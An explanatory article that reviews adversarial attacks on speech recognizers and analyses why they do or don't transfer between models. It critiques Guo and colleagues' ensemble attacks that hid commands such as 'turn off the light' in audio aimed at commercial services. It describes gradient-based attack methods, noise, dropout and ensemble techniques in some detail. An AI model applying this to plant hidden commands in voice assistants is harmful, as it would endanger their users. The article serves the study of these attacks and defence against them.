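# Irregular decision boundaries in speech recognition models and the difficulty of predicting which attacks transfer

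## How speech recognizers decide, and what a transferred attack is

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into text, now mostly with neural networks. Voice assistants, captioning services and phone call transcription depend on it. These networks share a weakness with the networks that classify images. Someone who knows how a network computes its output can make it produce different text by altering a recording so slightly that a listener hardly notices. Researchers call the altered recording an adversarial example. Sometimes an example that misleads one recognizer also misleads a second one that the attacker never examined. Sometimes it fails on the second or changes only some of the words, and it is hard to predict which will happen. One proposed explanation is that the boundaries between a recognizer's possible transcripts are irregular and differ from model to model. What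 those boundaries separate depends on how a recognizer converts sound to text.

### From waveform to transcript

A computer stores a half-second recording of someone saying "lock" as a list of numbers. At 16,000 samples a second, a common rate for speech, the list has 8,000 entries. Geometric accounts of adversarial examples treat the whole recording as a single point in a space of 8,000 dimensions, and every slightly altered version of it as another point close by.

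The recognizer first cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames, usually 20 milliseconds long, as Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *The Faults in our ASRs*, explain in their survey of attacks on speech systems. It then reduces each frame to a handful of features. The most common features are mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCC), and computing them takes four steps:

1. A discrete Fourier transform measures how strong each frequency is within the frame.
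2. A set of mel filters weights those frequencies roughly as human hearing does, with the emphasis on the range that carries speech.
3. A logarithm compresses the result, because perceived loudness grows much more slowly than physical intensity.
4. A discrete cosine transform rewrites the result as a sum of cosine waves. The recognizer keeps the components that hold most of the information and drops the rest.

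Engineers designed these steps by hand, so the network does not learn them.

Next the network turns the features into probabilities. DeepSpeech, an open-source recognizer that researchers have often attacked, has 28 possible labels for a frame: the 26 letters, a space, and a "blank" that stands for no letter. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes it as working at 50 frames a second, so "lock", which lasts half a second, fills 25 frames, and the network outputs 25 sets of 28 probabilities. There are 28²⁵ ways to label those frames, or about 10³⁶.

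That is not yet a word. People speak at different speeds, and the training data do not record which letter falls in which frame. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) gets round this with two operations, always in the same order: merge repeated neighbours, then delete the blanks. If an underscore stands for the blank, "ll_oo_cc_kk" becomes "lock". The blank also keeps double letters apart. "hheel_lloo" becomes "hello", while "hheellloo" collapses to "helo". Since many labellings give the same text, the probability of a transcript *p* for a recording *x* is a sum over all of them:

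$$\Pr(p \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \rightarrow p} \; \prod_i y^i_{\pi_i}$$

Here π is a labelling that reduces to *p*, and each term in the product is the probability the network assigns to label π<sub>i</sub> in frame *i*. The loss for a phrase is the negative logarithm of this sum, so the more likely a phrase is, the lower its loss.

Ideally the recognizer would output the most likely phrase, but it cannot search every phrase. Greedy decoding takes the best label in each frame and applies the two operations. Beam search follows several candidate labellings and then picks the most likely phrase among them. Carlini and Wagner refined one set of adversarial examples to work against greedy decoding. When they gave the same recordings to the same network with beam search, the output did not match the phrase they wanted, though it was often closer to that phrase than to the original. The decision boundary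 therefore depends on the whole chain from features to decoder, so two systems with identical weights can have different boundaries.

A CTC model treats the labels of different frames as independent of one another once the audio is given. It therefore cannot learn which words tend to follow which, and it needs a separate language model, as Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications*, point out. Encoder–decoder models drop the assumption. An encoder turns the recording into an internal representation, and a decoder then writes the transcript one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each token depends on the audio and on every token before it:

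$$\Pr(p \mid x) = \prod_t \Pr(p_t \mid p_1, \dots, p_{t-1}, x)$$

Speech2Text and OpenAI's Whisper both work this way. In such a model, a wrong token becomes part of the input for all later tokens, so one early error can change everything after it. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks against ASR*, attacked both models, using 80 log-filterbank values as features. These are roughly MFCCs without the last step.

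### Decision regions and boundaries

A classifier simpler than a speech recognizer might take a one-second clip and output one of nine labels, the digits one to nine. It gives every possible clip exactly one label, so it divides the space of clips into nine decision regions, one for each digit. The decision boundary is the surface where two regions meet. Close to it, a tiny change to the clip can change the label.

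The definition is the same for a recognizer, with transcripts in place of labels. The decision region of a string is the set of all recordings that the recognizer turns into that string. Because strings can have any length, there is no fixed list of outputs and so no fixed number of regions. For example, "lock", "look", "lokk" and "clock" each have their own region.

Some recordings produce no text. *PhantomSound* (2023), a paper about attacks on voice services, reports that Google's speech service rejected a mixed recording and returned nothing, and concludes that a recognizer's boundary is "non-contiguous". Counting "no output" as one more region describes the same observation more plainly. Either way, an attacker who gets an empty reply can't tell from it how to change the recording next.

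Transcripts, unlike digit labels, can also be more or less similar to each other. Zong, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, give the example of "paper" and "papers". These are different outputs, so a boundary runs between their regions. But a map that gave every transcript its own colour would make the step from "paper" to "papers" look as large as the step from "paper" to "open the door", so one also needs to measure how much the text has changed.

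Two measures are in common use. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into the other. From "paper" to "papers" it is 1. Zong and colleagues divide it by the length of the transcript, since one wrong letter does more damage to a short text than to a long one. Word error rate (WER) counts whole words:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

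where *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words and *N* is the number of words actually spoken. WER is the coarser measure. If the recording holds only the word "paper", the output "papers" has a WER of 100%, although a single letter is wrong. In "the paper is on the desk" the same slip costs 17%. WER can also go past 100%: if someone says "lock" and the output is "open the door", there is one substitution and there are two insertions for one spoken word, which makes 300%. Gao and colleagues cap the figure at 100%, so their numbers do not distinguish a fully wrong transcript from a long, runaway one.

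### How an attacker makes an adversarial example

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong transcript, and a targeted attack aims for a particular transcript the attacker has chosen. If the speaker says "lock", an untargeted attack succeeds if the transcript is anything else, while a targeted one might require "open". Some targets are harder to reach than others, and Abdullah and colleagues suggest in their survey that "clock" may be easier than "open".

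An untargeted attack can count as successful after a very small change to the transcript. Carlini and Wagner remark that turning "sentence" into "sentense" is of little use to an attacker, and Gao and colleagues, whose attacks are all untargeted, report how much the WER rises instead of counting successes. Carlini and Wagner count a targeted attack as successful only if the output matches the chosen phrase exactly, with no misspelling or extra character.

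Both kinds of attack reuse the machinery of training. During training, engineers keep the recordings fixed and adjust the network's weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the recording. Write δ for the change to the recording *x*, *y* for the correct transcript, *t* for the chosen one, *L* for the loss and ε for the limit on the size of the change:

- Untargeted: find the δ that makes *L*(*x* + δ, *y*) as large as possible, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
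- Targeted: find the δ that makes *L*(*x* + δ, *t*) as small as possible, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The attacker changes the recording in small steps. At each step she computes the gradient, the direction of change that raises the loss fastest. She moves the recording along it, or against it if the attack is targeted, and trims the total change whenever it exceeds the limit. Gao and colleagues took 50 steps for each recording. Carlini and Wagner allowed up to 5,000. They tried ten chosen phrases for each of 100 recordings and succeeded every time on the model they were attacking.

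Without a limit the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could replace the recording with a different one. Many studies express the limit as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) defines it as

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_x}{P_\delta}$$

with *P<sub>x</sub>* the average power of the recording and *P<sub>δ</sub>* that of the change. A higher ratio means a quieter change. At 30 decibels (dB) the speech has a thousand times the power of the change, and at 35 dB about three thousand times. Gao and colleagues worked at these two levels. Carlini and Wagner used a different scale, on which they compared the loudest point of the change with the loudest point of the recording, and their first method averaged −31 dB. That figure is not interchangeable with an SNR of 31 dB, because one scale uses peaks and the other averages.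 Such differences get in the way when one compares transfer between studies, since a louder change can carry a recording further past a boundary.

### Surrogate, target and transfer rate

All of this presupposes access to the network's weights, which the owner of a commercial service does not give away. An attacker can instead make her examples on a model that she can inspect, the surrogate model, and then try them on the one she cannot, the target model. (The word "target" does double duty in this literature. The target model is the second recognizer, and the phrase that a targeted attack aims at is something else, for which "chosen transcript" is a safer name.) An example transfers if it succeeds on both models, and the transfer rate is the share of the surrogate's successes that also succeed on the target:

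$$\text{transfer rate}(A \rightarrow B) = \frac{\text{examples that succeed on } A \text{ and on } B}{\text{examples that succeed on } A}$$

A targeted attack transfers only if the second recognizer also outputs the attacker's chosen transcript, whereas any wrong transcript is enough for an untargeted attack.

To measure transfer in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues started only from recordings that all their models transcribed correctly, because a target model could otherwise "fail" on a recording it would have got wrong anyway. They made examples on each of five models, tried them on the other four, and averaged the results, because examples made on model A may transfer to model B even when examples made on B do not transfer to A. An exact-match rate misses partial transfer. If the chosen transcript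 is "open the door" and the target model outputs "open the doors", the attempt counts as a complete failure. The 2018 paper on physical attacks reports edit distance for a similar reason, since it shows progress even when the success rate is still 0%.

### Two meanings of "irregular"

To measure how rough model A's decision boundary is, one can start from a recording, move in a fixed direction, and note the distance at which A's transcript changes. One then repeats the measurement from a slightly different recording or in a slightly different direction. If the distance hardly changes, the boundary is smooth in that neighbourhood, and if it varies a lot, the boundary is rough. Roughness is a property of one model, so measuring it doesn't require a second.

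Boundary mismatch between two models can be measured by starting from the same recording, moving in the same direction, and comparing the distances at which each model's transcript changes.

Irregularity in decision boundaries and mismatch between two models' boundaries do not imply each other. If models A and B had the same jagged boundary, every adversarial example that fooled A would also fool B. If both had perfectly flat boundaries some distance apart, an example that only just crossed A's boundary would stop short of B's. Transfer depends directly on mismatch. Irregularity might well produce mismatch if the bends come from accidents of training that turn out differently each time, but that claim needs separate evidence.

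The word "irregular" tends to blur the difference between roughness in one model's boundary and mismatch between the boundaries of different models. *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods* (Guo, Sun and colleagues, 2023) proposes irregular boundaries as one reason why attacks on speech transfer badly, and it uses the word in both senses. In one passage, the paper calls a speech model's boundary "sharply wavy and irregular", which describes roughness. In another, it deduces that the boundaries "between speech recognition models" may be irregular and unstable to explain why sounds shift differently from one model to the next, which is closer to mismatch.

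### The puzzle

Research on images had led people to expect attacks to transfer. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues made untargeted examples on one of five large image classifiers and tried them on the other four, which classified only 5% to 39% of the altered images correctly. In speech, studies up to 2022 mostly found that targeted attacks failed to transfer, with rates near zero even between recognizers of the same design. Part of this contrast comes from comparing untargeted attacks with targeted ones. When Liu and colleagues made targeted examples on a single image classifier, these almost never transferred with the chosen label, though a large share did when made on several classifiers together. Some speech attacks also transferred. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*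 (2021) reports that 5 of 10 commands transferred to other models at a moderate SNR when the attack included a noise model. But the difference between targeted and untargeted attacks does not fully explain why recognizers of the same design, which transcribe the same ordinary recordings correctly, gave different transcripts for the altered ones.

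## The claim that speech models have irregular boundaries

Poor transfer can serve as a defence. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposes giving the same recording to several recognizers and comparing their transcripts, since an adversarial example will probably fool only one of them. It attributes poor transfer to the "complexity and diversity" of speech recognizers, which is little more than a restatement.

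Guo and colleagues proposed a more specific reason in 2023. They studied how phonemes, the distinct sounds that make up words, change when an attacker turns an ordinary recording into an adversarial one. Some phonemes were easier to change into the intended sound than others, and the pattern differed from model to model. They based their claim about irregular boundaries on this comparison. They also believe that a speech model's boundary is less smooth than an image model's, because each sound depends heavily on its context. For images, they relied on earlier work, mainly the 2016 study by Liu and colleagues, and reported no experiments of their own.

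### One phoneme on the wrong side

The argument applies most directly to recognizers such as Kaldi, an open-source toolkit, which identify the phonemes in a recording and match them to words. These systems usually analyse each phoneme together with the ones before and after it. Guo and colleagues therefore treat three neighbouring phonemes as a single decoding unit. If the recognizer gets any of the three wrong, it may output a different word.

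Their example is an attack that turns "old" into "end". They write the phonemes of "old" as UW-I-D and those of "end" as IY-N-D. Both are wrong, and both are still there in the journal version. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMUdict*, a free pronouncing dictionary for speech technology, has OW-L-D for "old" and EH-N-D for "end", leaving aside the stress marks. (UW is the vowel of "food" and IY the vowel of "feed". The dictionary has no phoneme I.) With the correct phonemes, the attacker has three things to do:

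1. Move the vowel from OW to EH.
2. Move L to N.
3. Keep D recognizable as D, although it now follows N instead of L.

Suppose an attacker adjusts a recording until model A outputs "end", then tries it on model B. B also recognizes the N and D, but she changed the vowel only just enough for A, and B still labels it OW. B therefore hears OW-N-D, or "owned", and the attack fails even though two of the three phonemes are right. A longer command contains many phonemes, and an error in any of them makes the attack fail.

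In the paper's drawing of this, the first phoneme can be at any of three points, q, p and s, while a and b stand for the other two phonemes. All three points lie past A's boundary, so A outputs the command for qab, pab and sab. Only p and s lie past the target model's boundary, so qab fails on that model. The points p and s represent changes of different sizes to the sound.

The study also uses DeepSpeech, which outputs letters, so the argument applies to it only by analogy, with correct letters required instead of correct phonemes.

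### From phonemes to the shape of a boundary

The drawing is schematic, and its dots don't represent actual recordings. A second drawing, which marks ordinary recordings with yellow icons and adversarial ones with red, is also schematic. Guo and colleagues infer the irregularity from the phoneme comparison, but they don't report how many recordings they examined for phonemes, which phonemes resisted, or on which models. They also didn't measure how far any recording lay from a boundary, although Zong and colleagues had published boundary maps based on measurements a year earlier.

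Both observations about phonemes could occur without a rough boundary. If L turns into N more easily than OW turns into EH, the reason may be that N is closer to L than EH is to OW. If one model relabels a vowel sooner than another, their boundaries are mismatched, but both boundaries could still be flat. A vowel that stops between two flat boundaries would be EH for A and OW for B, and B would output "owned" as before.

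If B's boundary were irregular, a slightly different recording of "old" might need a much larger or smaller perturbation to change B's output. The phoneme comparison doesn't test for that.

Guo and colleagues argue for irregular boundaries indirectly. They reason that if a boundary swings back and forth over short distances, averaging over small random changes to the recording should smooth out the swings and help attacks transfer. They found that adding noise did help, up to a point. But noise would help with straight boundaries too, because an example that has to work despite fresh noise at every step must end up well inside A's region for the command, which makes it more likely to be past B's boundary as well.

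### Trials on three commercial services

Guo and colleagues ran these trials on the English speech recognition services of Baidu, iFlytek and Alibaba. The chosen transcript was "turn off the light". For each condition, they made 20 adversarial examples from 20 recordings. The surrogate in at least some of the trials was ASpIRE, a model built with Kaldi. At each optimization step, they added new random noise, with each value drawn uniformly from a range such as −4,000 to 4,000.

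They also tried dropout, which set a random half of the values to zero before each step, and scaling, which averaged the gradient over four copies of the recording at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 of its amplitude. Like the noise, both changes keep the example from depending too closely on one exact waveform.

The table gives the number of examples out of 20 that each service transcribed as the command. The last column, calculated from Baidu's counts, gives the range of true success rates compatible with each count at the 95% level (the exact binomial interval).

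| Condition | Baidu | iFlytek | Alibaba | 95% interval for Baidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1–32% |
| Noise ±4,000 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 27–73% |
| Noise ±8,000 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 23–68% |
| Noise ±12,500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0–17% |
| Noise ±17,500 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 6–44% |
| Noise ±20,000 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 36–81% |
| Noise ±25,000 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1–32% |
| Dropout | 13 | 12 | 11 | 41–85% |
| Scaling | 14 | 13 | 12 | 46–88% |

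Guo and colleagues describe a gradual rise, a peak at 20,000 and then a sharp fall, but the counts rise at once, drop to zero on all three services at 12,500, and then recover to their highest level. Chance is very unlikely to explain the zero. If Baidu's true rate at 12,500 were still the 45% suggested by its count at 8,000, 20 failures in a row would happen about six times in a million.

Three services from three different companies all fell to zero at the same noise level, so the cause is probably in the examples rather than the services' boundaries. Perhaps the optimization went wrong at that setting, but the paper doesn't report how many examples worked on the surrogate at each noise level, so we can't check. The paper attributes the overall pattern to very strong noise destroying the context of the original speech, and says that beyond 20,000 a new, adversarial context can replace it.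 That might explain a change around 20,000, but it doesn't explain the gap at 12,500.

Successes at the high end of the noise range also provide little evidence about the boundary near an ordinary recording, because those examples are so far from their starting points. The noise values appear to be for 16-bit audio, which runs from −32,768 to 32,767, so noise of ±20,000 spans about 61% of the full range. According to the paper, noise at that level "completely covered" the original recording.

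### Twenty recordings and two hundred queries

The intervals are wide, but 2 successes out of 20 and 13 out of 20 are too far apart for chance to be a good explanation, so dropout and scaling did make a difference. However, the counts for the different methods are too close to rank them. Noise at ±20,000, dropout and scaling had 12, 13 and 14 successes on Baidu, respectively, and a repeat of the experiment could easily reverse the order.

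How Guo and colleagues counted successes matters more. They sent each example to the service every 10 steps while making it, for a total of 200 queries, and counted it as a successful transfer if the service ever returned the command. In the dropout trials, success took about 80 queries. A transfer rate usually means the share of finished examples that work when tried once on the target model.

This could greatly inflate the figures. Suppose a service had only a 0.5% chance of returning the command at each query. If the queries were independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63%, which is roughly the success rate in the best conditions. Real queries are not independent, because the recording changes only a little in 10 steps, so the true inflation is smaller, though it is hard to say by how much.

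The same counting rule presumably applied to the attempts without noise, only 5 of 60 of which succeeded, so the comparison between conditions is more reliable than the rates themselves. An attacker who had to finish her example before trying it should expect a success rate below 60%.

The choice of carrier, the recording in which the attacker hides the command, also changed the results. Guo and colleagues found simple music easier to alter than music with many elements. They write that conversational carriers are "more robust to attacks" than music, but their conclusion reports a higher success rate for dialogue than for rock music. These statements conflict unless "robust" describes the finished adversarial example. They give no counts for either statement, or for their finding that inserting silent frames at ten random places in a four-second clip also helped.

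Different recordings lie at different distances from any boundary, even a straight one, so the effect of the carrier does not show that the boundaries are irregular. Some of the variation in the table may also come from the carriers, since the paper doesn't state whether the same 20 were used at every noise level.

### Combining three recognizers

If different models have boundaries in different places, an example that crosses several of them should have a better chance of crossing another model's boundary. Guo and colleagues therefore combined DeepSpeech, Kaldi and Google's Lingvo in two ways. The random gradient ensemble picks one model at each step and follows its gradient. The dynamic gradient weighting ensemble uses all three gradients and gives less weight to large ones, so that no single model dominates. Both also use noise and dropout.

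They made 20 examples with each method, five for each of four commands, using four-second pieces of music as carriers. The mean transfer rate over the three services was 0.69 for the random method and 0.59 for the weighted method. The paper concludes that the random method is better, but it had only six more successes in 60 attempts, 41 against 35. Even if all 60 attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 7 percentage points in favour of the weighted method to 27 in favour of the random one. On iFlytek the weighted method did better, with 14 successes against 12.

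In the table of noise trials, scaling, apparently with a single surrogate, succeeded in 39 of 60 attempts, and dropout succeeded in 36. If mismatched boundaries were the main obstacle, three surrogates should do visibly better than one, but these counts show little or no gain from the two extra recognizers. The comparison isn't clean, since the earlier trials used one command and these used four, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the services were again part of the optimization. The dropout setting also makes the combined methods look better, because 0.69 and 0.59 are the highest results from trials at different dropout rates, scored on commercial services.

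The paper then compares its methods with older attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's on DeepSpeech. A later attack on Lingvo hides the change from human listeners under other sounds. CommanderSong embeds a command in a song. It succeeded on Kaldi every time when the attackers fed the file in directly and 96% of the time when they played it aloud. Devil's Whisper builds a surrogate that imitates a particular commercial service and adjusts its examples based on that service's replies. Occam and Disappeared Command target commercial services directly. Their figures come from the original publications, and Guo and colleagues couldn't check them because neither code nor samples were available.

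The next table gives successes out of 20. Guo and colleagues added the signal-to-noise ratios (SNR, higher for a quieter change) in the text of the journal version.

| Attack | Alibaba | iFlytek | Baidu | Tencent | Microsoft | Mean rate | SNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.10 | up to 26.5 |
| Attack on Lingvo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.04 | – |
| CommanderSong | 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.22 | 19.0 |
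| Devil's Whisper | 6 | 14 | – | 8 | 16 | 0.55 | 17.3 |
| Occam | 20 | 20 | – | – | 20 | 1.00 | 14.1 |
| Disappeared Command | – | 13.8 | 14.9 | 16.5 | – | 0.76 | – |
| Random gradient | 14 | 12 | 15 | – | – | 0.69 | 13.3 |
| Weighted gradients | 8 | 14 | 13 | – | – | 0.59 | 17.7 |

Some of these counts are less reliable than they appear. The numbers for Devil's Whisper are doubled results from 10 examples, so 14 out of 20 represents 7 out of 10, with an interval from 35% to 93%. The fractions for Disappeared Command were converted from percentages. For Carlini and Wagner's attack on Baidu, the original table lists 2 out of 10, but the average is correct only if the count is 2 out of 20.

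The same 20 CommanderSong recordings fooled iFlytek 8 times and Baidu and Tencent twice each. Differing boundaries would produce such a gap, but with only 20 recordings, chance could too. Microsoft's service was easier to fool than the others with nearly every attack the researchers tried on it. A general weakness could explain this without any special relation between the service's boundary and that of a particular surrogate.

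iFlytek fits the idea of mismatch better. It resisted every example from DeepSpeech and from Lingvo but returned the command for 8 of those from Kaldi, and chance is an unlikely explanation for that. However, CommanderSong allowed changes of about 4,000 in amplitude and the other two attacks about 2,000. Guo and colleagues themselves suggest that the larger change may be why CommanderSong transfers better.

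The SNR column also shows that, with small exceptions, attacks succeeded more often when the change was louder. At 26.5 dB the song has about 440 times the power of the change, and at 13.3 dB only about 21 times. The random gradient method has the highest success rate of the paper's own attacks and the lowest ratio in the table. The journal text calls this ratio high, yet it partly attributes Occam's success to a ratio of 14.1 dB, which it considers low enough to make the hidden command more obvious to the recognizer. Because the methods make changes of different loudness, the table can't separate the effect of combining models from the effect of a louder change.

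The journal text also reports 50 recordings instead of the preprint's 20, 500 queries per example instead of 200, and a fifth command, "navigate to my home". Fifty recordings would narrow the interval around a rate of one half from about ±23 percentage points to about ±14. Yet both versions report the same means, 0.69 and 0.59, and the same scaling result, 65%.

The match between the two experiments' averages is odd, although a larger experiment can reproduce an earlier average. The preprint reports 41 and 35 successes in 60 attempts each, or 0.683 and 0.583, which round to 0.68 and 0.58. Getting 0.69 and 0.59 requires rounding first to 13.7 and 11.7 out of 20 and then rounding again. The text doesn't explain how 50 recordings led to the same two figures, so the preprint's counts are safer to use.

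### How much the similarity of boundaries mattered

Early in the paper, Guo and colleagues state that if two models have similar decision boundaries, adversarial examples will affect both in the same way. After the trials, they write that boundary similarity has "a limited impact" on the transfer rate, and that the robustness of the features in the recording may matter more. They cite *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* for this, but don't describe the analysis behind it.

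The remark can't be literally true, because whether an example transfers depends, by definition, on which side of the target model's boundary it lies. A more charitable reading is that the overall resemblance between two models matters less than how far an example lies inside the surrogate's region for the command. This reading fits the results rather well, since noise, dropout, scaling and loudness could all push an example further into that region. But an example that far inside would also transfer if the target's boundary were smooth and merely in a different place, so on this reading irregularity explains little.

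The paper's only hint about the shape of a boundary comes from its test of defences. The researchers added weak random noise to 20 of their adversarial examples before sending them to the three services. With noise of ±500, about 1.5% of the full range, 2 of the 20 succeeded on each service, compared with between 8 and 15 for the combined methods without a defence. Resampling the audio to between 5,200 and 6,000 Hz left at most 2 successes.

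The space of four-second clips has about 64,000 dimensions, so random noise moves a clip mostly along a smooth boundary and hardly at all towards it. An example that weak noise easily spoils may therefore sit in a thin or jagged part of the command's region, which would mean that the services themselves have irregular boundaries. Guo and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and the fragility could have simpler causes. Because speech features are logarithmic, even weak noise changes the quiet frequency bands a great deal. And if the researchers picked these examples by querying the services, many of them may have been only just inside the region.

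Nobody can repeat the trials exactly, because the paper gives no version numbers or test dates for the services. Its figures describe how older recognizers and unspecified versions of commercial systems behaved around 2023. The older recognizers, DeepSpeech, Kaldi's ASpIRE and Lingvo, had been targets of attacks in 2018 and 2019. Later work on combined surrogates has dropped the queries to the target model, as in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024).

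## How small differences between models change the outcome of an attack

An attacker who cannot see the target model's outputs must rely on the surrogate's gradient. For small steps along that gradient, one can calculate how much of the change in the surrogate's loss carries over to the target's.

### One step along the surrogate's gradient

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, did this calculation for classifiers, and it holds for any recognizer with a differentiable loss. Call the surrogate A and the target B, and write *g<sub>A</sub>* and *g<sub>B</sub>* for the gradients of their losses at the same recording. An untargeted attack takes one step of length ε along *g<sub>A</sub>*:

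$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \frac{g_A}{\|g_A\|}$$

If the step is small enough for B's loss to behave like a straight slope, that loss changes by the product of δ and *g<sub>B</sub>*:

$$\Delta L_B \approx \delta \cdot g_B = \varepsilon \, \|g_B\| \cos\theta$$

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients, and its cosine is the gradient alignment. An attack computed on B would have a cosine of 1, so the alignment is the fraction of a direct attack's effect that remains when the attack is computed on A instead. The size of B's gradient also matters, because it measures how strongly B reacts to small changes. The size of A's gradient cancels out. The same formula holds for a targeted attack, with the sign reversed.

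Suppose B's boundary is flat, perpendicular to B's gradient, and a distance *d* from the recording. A step at an angle θ to the gradient moves toward the boundary by only a fraction cos θ of its length, so it must be *d*/cos θ long to reach it. With an alignment (cos θ) of 0.5, the attacker needs a step twice as long as in a direct attack, and with an alignment of 0.05 she needs one 20 times as long. A factor of 20 in amplitude is 26 dB, so if a direct attack on B works at a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 dB, the transferred one works only at about 9 dB, where the speech has about eight times the power of the change. If the alignment is zero or negative, the step never reaches the boundary.

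An alignment of 0.05 is about six times what chance would typically give for a one-second recording of 16,000 samples. In a space with that many dimensions, two random directions are usually almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 1/√16,000, or 0.008, positive or negative.

### Nearly perpendicular gradients, overlapping boundaries

Liu and colleagues measured how closely the gradients of their five large image classifiers aligned and found average cosines between 0.01 and 0.04, even for networks of the same family. They describe the gradients as orthogonal, which is nearly right, but these cosines are still above the roughly 0.003 that chance would give for images of the usual size for these networks (224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or about 150,000 numbers).

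The flat-boundary estimate implies that the transferred attacks should have needed 25 to 100 times the step of a direct attack. The changes that transferred were large. When the typical change per pixel was only 1.2 to 1.6 on a scale of 255, every altered image fooled the surrogate, but the other classifiers still got 84% to 100% of them right. With a single step along the surrogate's gradient and a typical change of about 23.5, the others got only 7% to 25% right. With random noise of the same size, they got 67% to 86% right. The surrogate's gradient therefore contained a good deal of information about the other networks, despite the tiny cosines.

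Liu and colleagues also plotted the decision regions of all five networks in one plane through a photograph of an anemone fish. One axis was the gradient of VGG-16, one of the five, and the other was a random direction. The boundaries of the networks' correct regions lay close together. This is only one plane through one photograph, but it shows that two models' gradients can be nearly perpendicular at a point while their boundaries are in similar places further out. Transfer depends on where those boundaries are, which the cosine between gradients at the starting point does not measure.

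A correlation between gradient alignment and transfer could also come from something else that similar models share. In *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019) controlled the alignment directly while training pairs of small networks to recognize handwritten digits. After each update that improved accuracy, they made another that pushed the cosine between the two networks' gradients towards a chosen value. They also kept the gradients similar in size, so that size could not account for the outcome. Training this way reduced accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

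The table shows the share of untargeted examples that transferred between the two networks in a pair, across 20 pairs per condition. Each range covers transfer in both directions. One attack takes many small steps using only the sign of the gradient. The other, designed by Carlini and Wagner for images, looks for a small change that makes the surrogate misclassify the input with high confidence.

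| Training goal | Mean cosine | Transfer, sign attack | Transfer, Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 27–31% | 4–5% |
| Parallel gradients | – | 72–74% | 69–70% |
| Perpendicular gradients | 0.00 | 12–13% | 2% |
| Opposite gradients | −0.91 | 44–49% | 46–49% |

Parallel gradients greatly increased transfer, and perpendicular ones cut it by about half, so alignment has an effect of its own, at least in small networks on an easy task. The last row contradicts the formula, which predicts that with a cosine of −0.91, an attack on one network should make the other more certain of the right answer. Transfer was instead far higher than with no penalty.

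Perpendicular gradients also give little protection against an attacker who has both models. A direction halfway between two perpendicular gradients has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so fooling both models takes a step only 1.4 times as long as fooling one. Adam and colleagues give a factor of two, but they average the two gradients without correcting for the shorter step that results. Combining surrogates helps less against a model the attacker has not seen. If that model's gradient has a cosine of 0.03 with each of three mutually perpendicular surrogate gradients, its cosine with their average is only about 0.05.

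### When the slope changes along the way

The formula assumes that B's slope stays the same for the whole step. A better approximation adds a term for the change in slope:

$$\Delta L_B \approx \varepsilon \, \|g_B\| \cos\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2 \kappa$$

where κ is the curvature of B's loss along the direction of the step. (In matrix form, κ = *u*ᵀ*Hu*, with *u* the unit vector along *g<sub>A</sub>* and *H* the matrix of second derivatives of B's loss.) The two terms are equal in size when

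$$\varepsilon = \frac{2\,\|g_B\|\,|\cos\theta|}{|\kappa|}$$

If the gradient has size 1 and the curvature is 0.1, the curvature term in a direct attack equals the gradient term at a step length of 20. In an attack transferred between two models with an alignment of 0.05, the terms are equal at a step length of 1. The worse the alignment, the shorter the step at which curvature decides the outcome, and attacks between poorly aligned models need long steps.

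Curvature can help or hurt the attacker. If κ is −0.1 and the alignment is 0.05, B's loss rises until a length of 0.5, then falls back to its starting value at a length of 1. If κ is +0.1 and the alignment is −0.9, the loss falls at first but is higher than at the start beyond a length of 18. The quadratic is only a local approximation, so it is better for finding where the straight-line forecast fails than for predicting the loss far beyond that point.

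The networks with opposite gradients may be an example of the second case. Adam and colleagues offer two explanations. One, that the gradients weren't perfectly opposite, is weak because the formula predicts a falling loss for any negative cosine. The other is that the attack passes over a peak in the target's confidence and comes down on the far side. Liu and colleagues' plot fits this explanation. When they moved the photograph against VGG-16's gradient, which should make the correct label more likely, they still reached the boundary much sooner than in a random direction. They attribute this to the changing slope of the loss.

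In another experiment, curvature hardly mattered. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, included the second-order term when searching for adversarial directions and found almost the same direction as the gradient. They had to change the network for this test because its usual units (rectified linear units) make its scores piecewise linear, so the second derivatives are zero except at the kinks, where they don't exist. Such a network can have a very crooked boundary even though its curvature is zero at almost every point, so κ at the original recording may be a poor guide to the boundary's shape farther away.

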